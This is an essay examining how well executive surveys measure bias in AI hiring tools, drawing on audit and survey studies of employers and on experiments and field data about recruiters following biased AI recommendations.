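In 2021, the software company DataRobot surveyed more than 350 people in the United States and Britain about their own organisations' experience of AI bias. DataRobot's *81% of Technology Leaders Want Government Regulation of AI Bias* (2022) reports that 36% of organisations had "experienced challenges or direct business impact" because of bias in their algorithms. Of those, 62% had lost revenue, 61% had lost customers, 43% had lost employees and 35% had incurred legal fees.

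An organisation could face a challenge without losing money. For example, a data scientist could have spent a week correcting a model before anyone used it. But the announcement's subtitle says one in three organisations "faced direct business impact", and TechNewsWorld's *More Than One in Three Firms Burned by AI Bias* says 36% suffered losses. By DataRobot's own figures, about 22% of all organisations lost revenue.

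CIO Dive also described the respondents imprecisely. Its report began with the fears of "executives", but the sample included IT managers, data scientists and heads of software development as well as chief information officers. Some of their organisations only planned to use AI, so they had less opportunity to be harmed by it.

According to TechNewsWorld, respondents also said that their organisations' algorithms had contributed to bias by gender (34%), age (32%) and race (29%). If these are shares of all respondents, almost as many reported gender bias as reported harm from any kind of bias (36%). If they are shares of only those who reported harm, about 12% of all respondents reported gender bias.

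*Nearly Half of AI Professionals are Very to Extremely Concerned*, DataRobot's 2019 survey report, covers more than 350 managers involved in buying AI. In the later survey, 54% had deep concerns about bias. The increase from nearly half may be real, but the later sample included people who built AI rather than only people who bought it.

In the summer of 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY ran an anonymous online survey of 975 executives with "chief" in their titles and some responsibility for AI. They worked at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, across 21 countries. EY's *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) says that 99% of organisations reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and lists the most common risks as non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs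 (53%).

The most natural reading is that 53% of the organisations had encountered biased outputs. Those outputs did not necessarily cost them money, because the losses, which EY put at $4.4 million on average, cover every kind of AI risk. The announcement also does not specify which groups the outputs were biased against, or whether "biased" referred to groups of people at all. Like the announcements from DataRobot and Resume Builder, it gives the results without the wording of the question.

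EY's percentages are much higher than those in some other business surveys. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of any kind from AI, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. That is smaller than the share of EY's respondents who reported biased outputs. The most common consequence in McKinsey's survey was inaccuracy, reported by 30%.

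The range is even wider for AI "incidents". Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* found that 95% of companies had experienced one within two years. Shadow AI Watch cites survey data from Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, in which only 8% of organisations reported one in 2025. The surveys probably reached different kinds of company, and respondents probably defined "incident" differently, since companies' actual experiences cannot have differed that much. For example, a manager may count every wrong answer from a chatbot or only the cases that reached the legal department.

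Several of these sponsors benefit from high figures. EY and Infosys advise companies on managing AI, and DataRobot described its team as working on "trusted AI" for banks and insurers. This gives them little reason to define bias narrowly, though it does not make their results false.

### How answers vary with the respondent

Female executives worry more about AI bias than male executives do. *AI for All* (2025) reports on a March 2024 survey by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates of leaders in its global network. In the survey, 65% of C-suite women were concerned about AI introducing bias into hiring and promotion decisions, compared with 43% of C-suite men. These figures come from 124 women and 315 men. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 22-point gap would be about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

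In a survey by IMD and its partners, 82% of women were concerned about bias in generative AI, compared with 72% of respondents overall. If roughly half the respondents were women, the figure for men would have been about 62%.

A survey's overall result therefore depends on the share of respondents who are women. About 49% of the 439 C-suite leaders in the Russell Reynolds survey were concerned. If the survey had included equal numbers of women and men, and each group had answered the same way, the figure would have been 54%, a majority. Harvard's survey included only women, and would probably have found less concern among their male colleagues.

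Russell Reynolds suggests that women are more alert to the risk because they have faced more gender bias in their own careers. Neither survey tested this, but it is more plausible than the idea that women worry because they know less about the technology. In IMD's survey, women felt more competent than men at catching bias. In spring 2026, 40% of women leaders told Russell Reynolds that their teams used generative AI in their daily work, compared with 33% of men. *The AI Gender Gap Isn't Appearing in Leadership Ranks* (McShane and Pye, 2026), which reports that result, also repeats that women leaders are more concerned about bias, but it cites the firm's earlier research and gives no new figure.

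Answers also vary with the executive's rank. In an earlier EY survey, from March and April 2025, 18% of chief executives said their organisations had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with a C-suite average of 33%. Companies with sceptical chief executives may really have weaker controls. But EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that chief executives were consistently the least likely to claim strong controls. Since a company's controls shouldn't depend on which executive answers the survey, this suggests that part of the difference lies in the respondents rather than in their companies.

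EY compared these executives with consumers from a separate survey. Averaged over a range of principles for responsible AI, 53% of consumers were concerned, compared with 38% of chief executives and between 23% and 28% of executives in other roles. Consumers were also more than twice as likely as executives to worry that organisations would fail to hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI (58% compared with 23%). Fairness is only one of the principles averaged, so the gap on bias alone could be larger or smaller. Even so, the executives EY surveyed seem much less worried than those IMD surveyed, perhaps partly because of how IMD recruited its respondents.

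Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) also found executives more positive about AI than the public. In April 2026, 90% of 105 corporate leaders expected AI to be a net benefit to society within five years, compared with 70% of 1,000 American adults. Just Capital, which polls Americans on how companies should behave, surveyed only members of the public who used AI or had some interest in it. That excluded about a fifth of adults, who were probably less enthusiastic, so the true gap is likely to be wider than 20 points.

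### Why the percentages cannot be combined

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | 2021 | over 350 technology managers and specialists | "challenges or direct business impact" from AI bias | 36% |
| Russell Reynolds Associates | March 2024 | 439 C-suite leaders in the firm's network | concern about bias in hiring and promotion | women 65%, men 43% |
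| Resume Builder | October 2024 | about 480 managers at companies using AI to hire | AI recommendations biased at least rarely | about 96% |
| IMD and partners | late 2024 | up to 469 people, mostly from the partners' networks | concern about bias in generative AI | 72% |
| EY | summer 2025 | 975 C-suite leaders at large companies | biased outputs among AI risks | 53% |
| Resume.org | August 2025 | about 800 managers at companies using AI to hire | AI recommendations biased at least rarely | 95% |

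Averaging these results would be meaningless because the surveys ask different questions. Suppose the retail chain's screener gives older applicants lower scores but treats men and women alike, and this has not yet lost the chain any money or caused it any trouble. A head of HR who knew this and answered truthfully would tell IMD that she is concerned, tell Resume Builder that the software is sometimes biased and that the bias concerns age, and tick "biased outputs" for EY. She would also tell DataRobot that bias has had no impact on the business. Three of her answers would sound like yes and one like no, and none would be about gender or race.

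Some people use the word "bias" for errors that have nothing to do with age or any other characteristic that discrimination law recognises. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington policy research organisation, told TechNewsWorld that he would define AI bias as a consistent error in accuracy. By that definition, a program that orders too many umbrellas every week is biased. Statisticians have long used the word this way, and a survey of data scientists and IT managers probably includes some people who do too.

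The surveys also cover different periods. DataRobot's respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, and most were probably thinking of programs that score customers or predict sales. By the time of EY's survey, large companies were also using chatbots and AI agents, so biased output can appear in more places even if each system is fairer than its predecessors.

Some surveys bundle bias with other subjects. McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization* lists a barrier to adopting AI that combines concerns about bias, intellectual property and job replacement, so an executive worried only about copyright would be counted with one worried about racial discrimination. Other questions presuppose bias. IBM's *Championing Female Leadership in the Age of AI* reports that 73% of business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa believe having more women in leadership is important for mitigating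 gender bias in AI. A leader who thinks AI has little gender bias has no good way to answer that question.

The large business surveys of 2026 have not filled this gap. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations in May and June. It included "equity and fairness" in a list of risks that organisations are working to reduce, but did not separate gender from race or ask whether anyone had encountered a problem. Just Capital's published results cover jobs, safety and the environment but have no separate figure for bias. The latest survey in the table with separate figures for gender and race is Resume.org's from August 2025, which covered managers of every rank.

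## How far executives' answers can establish that bias exists

Suppose the retail chain's screener marks women down. The chain's chief executive will report this in a survey only if someone has tested the screener and found the gap, and the chief executive has heard the result, understood it and is willing to admit it. Another chief executive, whose company has a fair screener, may report bias because of a newspaper article.

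### From a biased system to a "yes"

Many companies never test their AI for bias. According to EY, nearly three-quarters of companies had integrated AI into their initiatives by spring 2025, but only a third had responsible controls for the models they were using. The trade magazine Vision Monday reports that 39% of American executives in one survey said nobody at their company was responsible for identifying implicit bias in AI.

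A test can also miss the bias if it uses too few applications or, as at pymetrics, combines jobs that need separate figures. Even when a test finds bias, the executive who fills in the survey may not know about it. The chain bought its screener, so the vendor's developers may know about the gap when nobody at the chain does. Executives may also be unaware of tools that employees build themselves. In EY's summer 2025 survey, two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy their own AI agents, and half of those companies said they lacked a high level of visibility into this activity.

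Executives then have to understand what they are told. EY tested their knowledge by asking them to match five AI-related risks with the right controls. EY's longer report on the survey, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, shows that 12% of respondents got all five right. EY's announcement says that "on average" only 12% answered correctly, which could be mistaken for an average score. Someone with a 65% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all five right about 12% of the time, so the typical executive may have matched three or so correctly.

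About a quarter of chief information officers and chief technology officers got all five right, compared with 11% of chief risk officers, 6% of chief executives and 3% of chief marketing officers. This is fair evidence that many executives don't know how to control AI risks, though EY decided which answers were right and sells advice on the subject. It is weaker evidence that they would fail to recognise bias, because a chief executive could pick the wrong control and still remember an audit in which women scored lower than men.

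Finally, an executive who knows of bias must be willing to report it. Admitting that the screener disadvantages women could help a rejected applicant's lawyers, so a cautious executive might answer no even in an anonymous survey. Fear of liability can also discourage the company from testing the screener in the first place, since it might have to hand over the result in court, and the executive can then honestly say that she knows of no bias.

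However, some people do admit to unlawful conduct. In *Investigating Prisoner Reentry*, Pager and Western (2009) asked New York employers about applicants with criminal records. Several said they ruled out all such applicants, although city law forbids a blanket ban.

An executive may also answer "yes" when her company has no biased system. She may have seen the claim that 44% of AI systems are gender-biased and assume that her company's software is too. She may count a chatbot's factual mistakes as bias. Or she may feel that a vigilant company ought to have found bias by now, especially if last year's surveys reported that most companies had.

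An executive can give an informed "yes" only if the company tested for bias and the executive received the result, understood it and was willing to report it. If each of these four steps succeeds 70% of the time, executives at only 24% of the companies with a biased system will give an informed "yes". The other 76% will say "no" or guess.

### Working back from the answers to the bias

In EY's summer survey, 53% of executives reported biased outputs. EY's longer report describes these organisations as "negatively impacted" by bias, so an executive whose biased screener had caused the company no trouble might properly have answered no. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that the question was whether the company has a biased system. Then:

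*q* = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *q* is the share of executives who answer yes, and *p* is the true share of companies with a biased system. *S* is the chance of a "yes" from a company that has one, and *F* is the chance of a "yes" from a company that does not. The first term counts the correct yeses and the second counts the mistaken ones. Subtracting *F* from both sides gives *q* − *F* = *p* × (*S* − *F*), and so:

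*p* = (*q* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*)

The survey provides only *q*. Nobody has measured *S* or *F* for executives and AI, so their values in the table below are all assumptions. The last column shows the sampling error in *p* for 975 respondents, treating *S* and *F* as known.

| *S* (assumed) | *F* (assumed) | Share of companies with a biased system, if 53% say yes | Sampling margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
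| 0.80 | 0.40 | 33% | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 6 |
| 0.544 | 0.40 | 90% | 22 |
| 0.582 | 0.45 | 61% | 24 |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 25% | 26 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | anything from 0% to 100% | no limit |

A third of companies have a biased system under the first pair of assumptions, and six in seven do under the second. Neither pair is absurd. In the first, executives say yes readily, and in the second, they seldom say yes without a reason but often fail to hear about a problem.

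The next three rows assume that 24% of executives at companies with a biased system know about it and say so, as calculated in the chain of steps, and that all other executives answer from a general impression of AI. If 40% of those answering from a general impression say yes, then *F* is 0.40 and *S* is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.40, or 0.544. (This ignores executives reassured by a test that found no bias.) A few months of bad publicity might raise that 40% to 50%, which would cut the estimate of *p* from 90% to 25% for the same survey result.

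If *S* equals *F*, executives at companies with biased systems are as likely to say yes as other executives. The share of yeses would then be 53% whether every company had a biased system or none did, and the survey would give no information about *p*. By itself, the 53% figure rules out only pairs in which *S* and *F* are both above 53% or both below it. For example, *S* cannot be 50% if *F* is 20%, because no mixture of those two groups could produce 53%.

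A poll's usual margin of error does not account for uncertainty about *S* and *F*. For 975 people drawn at random, it would be about 3 percentage points on the 53%. Converting the answer into an estimate of *p* means dividing that margin by *S* − *F*, so 3 points become 8 in the first row and 26 in the fifth. Even 26 points is small compared with the differences between the rows' estimates. A sample of 100,000 executives would shrink the margins to a tenth of their size, but the estimates would still depend on the same assumptions.

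Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the rapid test with a laboratory method and found that the rapid test caught 208 of 221 true infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those errors lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%.

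The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the study that compared a commercial HIV test with a laboratory result. That study included more than 250 people, whereas executive surveys have had no such check. Edwards and colleagues think that missing information about the test's accuracy may be the biggest obstacle to using the formula.

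Differences between groups or years in the share of executives who report bias may not reflect differences in bias itself. Suppose 30% of companies have a biased system in both 2025 and 2026, and 80% of executives at those companies report bias in both years. If news coverage raises the share of executives at the other companies who wrongly report bias from 30% to 40%, the overall share reporting bias rises from 45% to 52%, even though the bias hasn't changed. Similarly, female and male executives may report bias at different rates because they differ in how often they notice it, how readily they assume it, or both.

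### Employers' answers compared with their conduct

Researchers have occasionally compared what people say in surveys with what they do. In the classic case, from the early 1930s, the Stanford professor Richard LaPiere drove across the United States with a young Chinese student and the student's wife. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the proprietors to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 who replied, more than 90% said no.

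Those proprietors discriminated far less in person than in their written answers, perhaps because turning away people who have already arrived is awkward. Most later research has found the opposite, that people describe themselves as more tolerant than their conduct shows. The best-known study of employers is *Walking the Talk?* (2005) by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian. It grew out of a chapter of Pager's doctoral dissertation, *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2002).

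Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair were the same race and had equivalent qualifications, but one, chosen at random, said he had served 18 months in prison for a drug felony. About six months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers and described a hypothetical applicant called Chad, who was 23, had similar qualifications and had just served 12 months for a drug felony. Chad was white or Black, to match the pair who had applied to that employer. Of the employers, 177 (51%) took part in the survey.

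| | White applicant with a record | Black applicant with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Employers "very" or "somewhat" likely to hire him, according to the survey | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| Employers who called him back | 17% | 5% |

Some of this difference was inevitable because Chad had no rivals, whereas the real applicants were competing with everyone else who answered the advertisement. Pager therefore used white applicants without a criminal record as the baseline, and 34% of them got a callback. White men with a record got callbacks at half that rate, and Black men with a record at about 15% of that rate. On this fairer comparison, the discrepancy was only marginally significant for white applicants but remained very large for Black applicants.

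The result on race matters most for surveys about bias. The survey showed no racial gap, even though each employer heard about only one version of Chad and so could not compare a white applicant with a Black one. In practice, white men with a record were more than three times as likely as Black men with a record to get a callback. A researcher with only the telephone survey would have concluded that these employers did not discriminate by race.

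Pager also tested what employers said about a much less sensitive subject, whether they check references. In the survey, 61% said they always did and another 31% said they sometimes did. The applicants had listed references whose voicemail Pager controlled, and only four of the 350 employers called. Many employers check references later in the process, and only 14% said they did so before interviewing, but the four are still just 4.7% of the 85 employers who called an applicant back. Employers had little reason to lie about this. They were probably describing their usual procedure as they imagined it, and an executive who says that her company audits its AI for bias could be doing the same.

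#### Did the answers predict anything?

Employers' answers could be wrong on average and still be useful if those who sounded more willing to hire really were. Pager and Quillian had both a survey answer and a callback record for 156 employers. Seven of the 96 who had said they were likely to hire Chad called back the applicant with a criminal record (7.3%), as did four of the 60 who had said they were unlikely to (6.7%). Other researchers have often cited this as proof that survey answers don't predict behaviour.

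Pager and Quillian's study was too small to prove that employers' answers were unrelated to their callbacks. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, point out that it rests on 11 callbacks. They calculated that a study like this one would have detected a strong link between answers and callbacks between 22% and 66% of the time, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. Pager and Quillian put "somewhat likely" together with "very likely". Two of the 22 employers who were "very likely" to hire Chad called back, compared with one of the 32 who were "very unlikely". With the original grouping, Brauer and colleagues put the probability that the more willing employers called back more often at 52%. With three other groupings, it was between 76% and 81%.

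The counts also give rough estimates of *S* and *F*. If we treat employers who called back as truly willing, seven of the 11 willing employers said yes in the survey (64%), as did 89 of the 145 others (61%). An *S* of 0.64 and an *F* of 0.61 would make a survey nearly worthless for estimating how many employers are willing. But with only 11 employers in the first group, the true *S* could be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.89, and a single callback is a poor measure of willingness.

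The reanalysis is only about this link between individual answers and callbacks. It doesn't explain away the difference between 62% and callback rates of 17% and 5%, or the racial gap that didn't appear in the survey.

#### Later studies in New York and Germany

Pager and Western repeated the exercise in New York, where a criminal record cut the rate of callbacks and job offers from 28% to 15%. In a later survey, 26% of the 385 employers who responded said they would probably or definitely be willing to hire someone with a record. That is much closer to what employers actually did than the Milwaukee result. But the New York survey asked about applicants with criminal records in general, while the Milwaukee one described a likeable young man with good references. Milwaukee employers had also been less willing when asked a general question, with 49% saying they would hire such an applicant.

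New York employers' remarks to applicants in person were more informative. Among applicants with a record who spoke to an employer, none of those who got an openly negative reaction received a callback or an offer, while about a third of those who got a sympathetic reaction did. Most employers gave no clear reaction, and race mattered most among these employers, with 32% of white applicants receiving a callback or an offer, compared with 11% of Black applicants.

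Forster and Neugebauer (2024) ran the largest recent test, in Germany, and reported it in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They sent 3,002 applications to advertised jobs and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical profiles in a survey and asked about inviting the applicants. The survey answers did not match the real responses well, even after the researchers excluded people who gave socially desirable answers or put in too little effort.

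Pickett (2025) called this study invalid because the two halves were not nearly identical. They used different names, photographs and settings, and some of the applicants' characteristics took different values. Forster and Neugebauer (2025), in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, replied that a perfect match would not have solved the problem, because real applicants compete with a pool of others that no survey can reproduce exactly. The argument has continued. FORRT's *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a further reanalysis from 2025 by Schimke and colleagues, with the title *Too Soon to Dismiss?*

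Pickett's objection is a good one against the claim that such surveys can never predict hiring. It gives little support to executive surveys about AI, whose questions are not matched to a particular decision. The employers in the hiring studies were also describing their own conduct, or at least that of their firm's managers, while an executive who answers a question about AI bias has to know how software treats thousands of people she never meets. No published study seems to have asked executives about bias in their AI systems and then tested those systems, so the hiring studies are the closest evidence, and they probably concern an easier question.

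### Who answers and who is asking

A 3-point margin of error assumes that every eligible executive had a known chance of taking part. EY does not explain how it found the 975 respondents to its summer survey. Its announcement also dates the research to July and August in one place and August and September in another, and gives the number of executive roles covered as both 10 and 11. These errors are small, but they reduce confidence in the details that EY left out.

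Resume Builder and Resume.org used an opt-in panel of people who volunteer to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Respondents qualify as managers by saying that they are. Someone who exaggerates a job title to get into the survey has no inside knowledge to report, so any "yes" from that person adds to *F*. If a tenth of the respondents were like this and all said yes, a result of 53% would mean that 48% of the real managers had said yes.

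Pager could check for this distortion because she had evidence about employers who refused the interview. About 24% of them had called back an applicant, the same as among those who agreed to it. She also compared her sample with a separate random sample of Milwaukee employers, and in both, 49% were willing to accept an applicant with a criminal record. These similarities make it less likely that her 51% response rate distorted the findings. Sponsors of AI surveys could publish similar checks, such as comparisons of large companies that answered with those that declined.

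A sponsor's commercial interest can affect which findings it promotes and how broadly it defines bias. EY, for example, emphasises that organisations with clear responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than those without them.

Principles may well reduce risks, but the executives reported both, and people who think highly of their company tend to give favourable answers about everything. The opposite result would also be plausible, because a company that looks harder for bias should find more of it. Only tests of the systems themselves could separate these explanations, and EY did none.

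### The best case for asking executives

Executives may know things that outsiders cannot find out. Companies seldom publish their internal audits, and a survey that promises anonymity is one of the few ways to collect what they have learned. In EY's survey, 72% of companies in technology, media and telecommunications said they had independent assessments of their AI governance and controls, as did 61% of companies in other industries. These assessments might examine only policies and committees, but if even a fraction of them included a test for bias, companies hold far more results than have been published.

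Admissions also deserve some weight when they go against the speaker's interest. A head of HR has good reason to keep quiet about a test in which the company's screener marked down Black applicants, so if she reports one, it probably happened. This argument is strong for specific admissions but weak for a tick beside "biased outputs" in a list of AI risks. An executive risks nothing by ticking a box in an anonymous survey, and she may even welcome a high total if she is asking the board for a bigger compliance budget. Anonymity makes people more willing to admit bias, but it also makes their admissions less convincing because it removes much of the risk of making them.

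Executives' answers are direct evidence on some questions, such as how many executives worry about bias. A survey can also show whether companies have given anyone the job of looking for bias. The 39% who said that nobody at their company was responsible for this could easily know it and had little reason to invent it. Claims about good practice need more caution, as the reference checks in Milwaukee showed, so the share of companies that say they "audit their AI" is better read as an upper limit on the share that do.

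Pager did not want researchers to abandon surveys. She argued that answers that overstate tolerance might still rank people or cities correctly. How well attitudes predict behaviour varies widely by subject. In the studies she reviewed, the correlation was above 0.85 for voting but close to zero for racial attitudes. The correlation for executives' answers about AI bias could be anywhere in between. Until someone measures it, ranking industries or countries by how many executives answer yes is a guess about where to look first.

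### A survey that could measure bias

A better questionnaire would ask about specific tests instead of impressions. It would ask which system the company last tested for gender or racial bias, when the test was done and by whom, which groups it covered, what measure it used, and what it found. Hardly anyone would answer "An audit in March found that our résumé screener had an impact ratio of 0.74 for women" without having seen a result. The questionnaire would also need to offer "nobody has tested it" and "I don't know" as answers, because a plain yes-or-no question makes respondents in either position guess.

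The questions should go to whoever receives the test results. In many companies, that will not be the chief executive. The researchers should draw companies at random from a business register and publish the full wording and the response rate.

To reduce executives' fear of liability, surveyors could use randomised response. Each executive tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell why any particular executive said yes. If 60 of every 100 say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 10 came from the roughly 50 who answered truthfully, which gives an estimate that 20% of all the executives would truthfully say yes. The method can only make executives more willing to report bias they know about, so it cannot reveal bias they have never heard of.

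Auditing some of the companies would add the most to the survey. Suppose 530 of 1,000 executives say yes, and auditors then test the systems of 100 randomly chosen companies whose executives said yes and 100 whose executives said no. They find bias at 60 of the "yes" companies and 30 of the "no" companies. The estimated share of companies with a biased system is then 0.53 × 60% + 0.47 × 30%, or about 46%, with a margin of roughly 7 points either way. The audits would also provide estimates of *S*, the share of companies with biased systems whose executives say yes (about 0.69), and *F*, the share of companies without biased systems whose executives say yes (about 0.39).

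This would be expensive. Detecting a gap of two percentage points takes thousands of paired applications, and the auditors would have to test each system with the company's own settings and decide beforehand how large a gap counts as bias. They would also need the companies' permission, and companies confident of passing would be the most likely to give it. So the researchers would have to ask every company for consent before choosing which to audit, and report how many refused.

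In this example, the survey adds little to the estimate. Auditing 200 randomly chosen companies would give a margin of 6.9 points without the survey and 6.7 points with its 1,000 answers. The survey would improve the estimate much more if executives were usually right. If *S* were 0.95 and *F* were 0.05, combining it with the same 200 audits would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

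## Whether biased outputs widen inequality in use

The retail chain's screener reinforces inequality only if recruiters act on its biased scores and their decisions are more unequal than they would have been without it. The effect must also last or feed into the data used to train later systems. Researchers have studied each of these conditions, but rarely more than one at a time.

### How often people follow biased advice

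Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which someone picked him.

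Participants had no advice in the first round and saw recommendations from a simulated AI system in the later ones. When severely biased, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. When moderately biased, it favoured White candidates about as strongly as three real embedding models did, or favoured the other group to the same degree. The table shows how often participants picked two White candidates and one other, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

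| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates. They resisted severe bias, but only slightly.

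Participants picked three of the four suitable candidates, so even those who followed the AI completely had to include one man from the other group. The 90% therefore does not mean that nine in ten of the chosen candidates were White. When the AI was severely biased toward White candidates for high-status jobs, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. Without advice, each of the four had about a 75% chance.

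That is still a very large effect, but the experiment made the advice easy to follow. The candidates were about equally good and participants had to favour one group, so any hint could settle the choice. A recruiter who sees that one applicant is better has more reason to overrule the software. The participants also had no business that a bad hire could harm. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible", which is why the team ran a laboratory experiment.

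Few things made participants less likely to follow the advice. Before choosing, some took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links race with status. Their choices were about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also appeared across all rounds combined, so it is weak evidence that the test helped people resist the AI in particular.

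Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes moved choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias that went against the stereotypes moved them by 49 points. These participants may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on AI recommendations once they noticed the bias.

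Managers may be especially inclined to follow AI. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 33% of executives and 35% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16% of workers without management duties. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that executives also said they checked AI output more often than workers did, yet they were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted.

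These answers are self-reports about work in general, so they do not show how often managers follow hiring recommendations. The survey also left out people who avoid AI. Recruiters may be warier than the respondents. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

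### Combining the AI's gap with the human gap

Suppose recruiters follow the AI in a share *f* of decisions and make the rest as they would have without it. Then:

final gap = *f* × AI gap + (1 − *f*) × human gap

The 2022 field experiment found an adjusted human gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. If recruiters with that gap follow GPT-3.5-turbo, which has a gap of +2.12, in half of their decisions (*f* = 0.5), the final gap is 0.5 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.86 points, slightly wider than their own. If they instead follow DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3.5, which both had a gap of −1.04, the final gap is 0.28 points. A biased model can therefore shrink the overall gap if its bias is in the opposite direction to the recruiters'. If recruiters followed either of these two models in about 61% of decisions, the gap would disappear, and if they followed it in all of them, they would favour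 Black names by 1.04 points.

The employer would still be unfair even if the final gap were only 0.28 points. Half of its decisions would favour White names by 1.6 points, and the other half would favour Black names by 1.04. An applicant who loses an interview because of his name has a good complaint, even if someone from the other group lost one elsewhere for the same reason.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives a rough idea of *f*. When the AI was severely biased in either direction, participants moved about 81% of the way from their unaided choices to the AI's for high-status jobs, and between 67% and 74% of the way for low-status jobs. An *f* of 0.5 would be too low if real recruiters behaved like these participants, but nobody has shown that they do.

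The effect of a tool's advice depends on whether people follow it, and they may follow it more readily for one group than for another. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on each defendant's risk score. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the recommendation of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A tool that gave both groups identical advice could therefore still produce a gap.

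The formula also assumes that either the AI or the recruiter makes each decision, but many employers use them in sequence. Suppose the retail chain's screener advances 32% of men and 30% of women, and a recruiter then interviews 50% of those men and 48% of those women. The chain interviews 16% of male applicants and 14.4% of female applicants. The impact ratio falls from 0.94 after the screener to 0.90 after the recruiter, because the recruiter's own ratio of 0.96 multiplies the screener's.

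Finally, AI advice can change recruiters' own judgments of candidates, so the gap in those judgments may change once they start using the AI. Comparisons of real hiring with and without AI don't require these assumptions.

### Hiring with and without AI

Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first given them a list of 100 candidates, which they can ignore. Recruiters cannot see names, photographs or gender. The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each way of choosing candidates, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected.

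| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.85 |

The figure for AI alone is hypothetical and assumes that Jobindex contacted the software's top candidates without a human check, as many for each job as its recruiters did. Under that assumption, replacing the recruiters would have widened the disparity, although giving them the software's list was associated with a narrower one. In jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.79 for people they picked from it and 0.88 for people they later found in their own searches.

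The 0.85 for recruiters who used the list is higher than both the AI's 0.70 and unaided recruiters' 0.81, so it can't be a simple mixture of the two. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations influenced how recruiters searched. The difference could also come from the jobs themselves, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed. The AI's own top candidates were slightly more balanced in the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.71) than across all jobs (0.70), so those jobs may have suited the women in the database a little better. The improvement over unaided recruiters was also small, at 0.04.

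The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, so they partly reflect which jobs were vacant. Vacancies cannot be the whole explanation, because when Kaya and Bogers compared people within each of 87 job categories, recruiters favoured men in about 85% of them. But even within a category, men and women may differ in experience.

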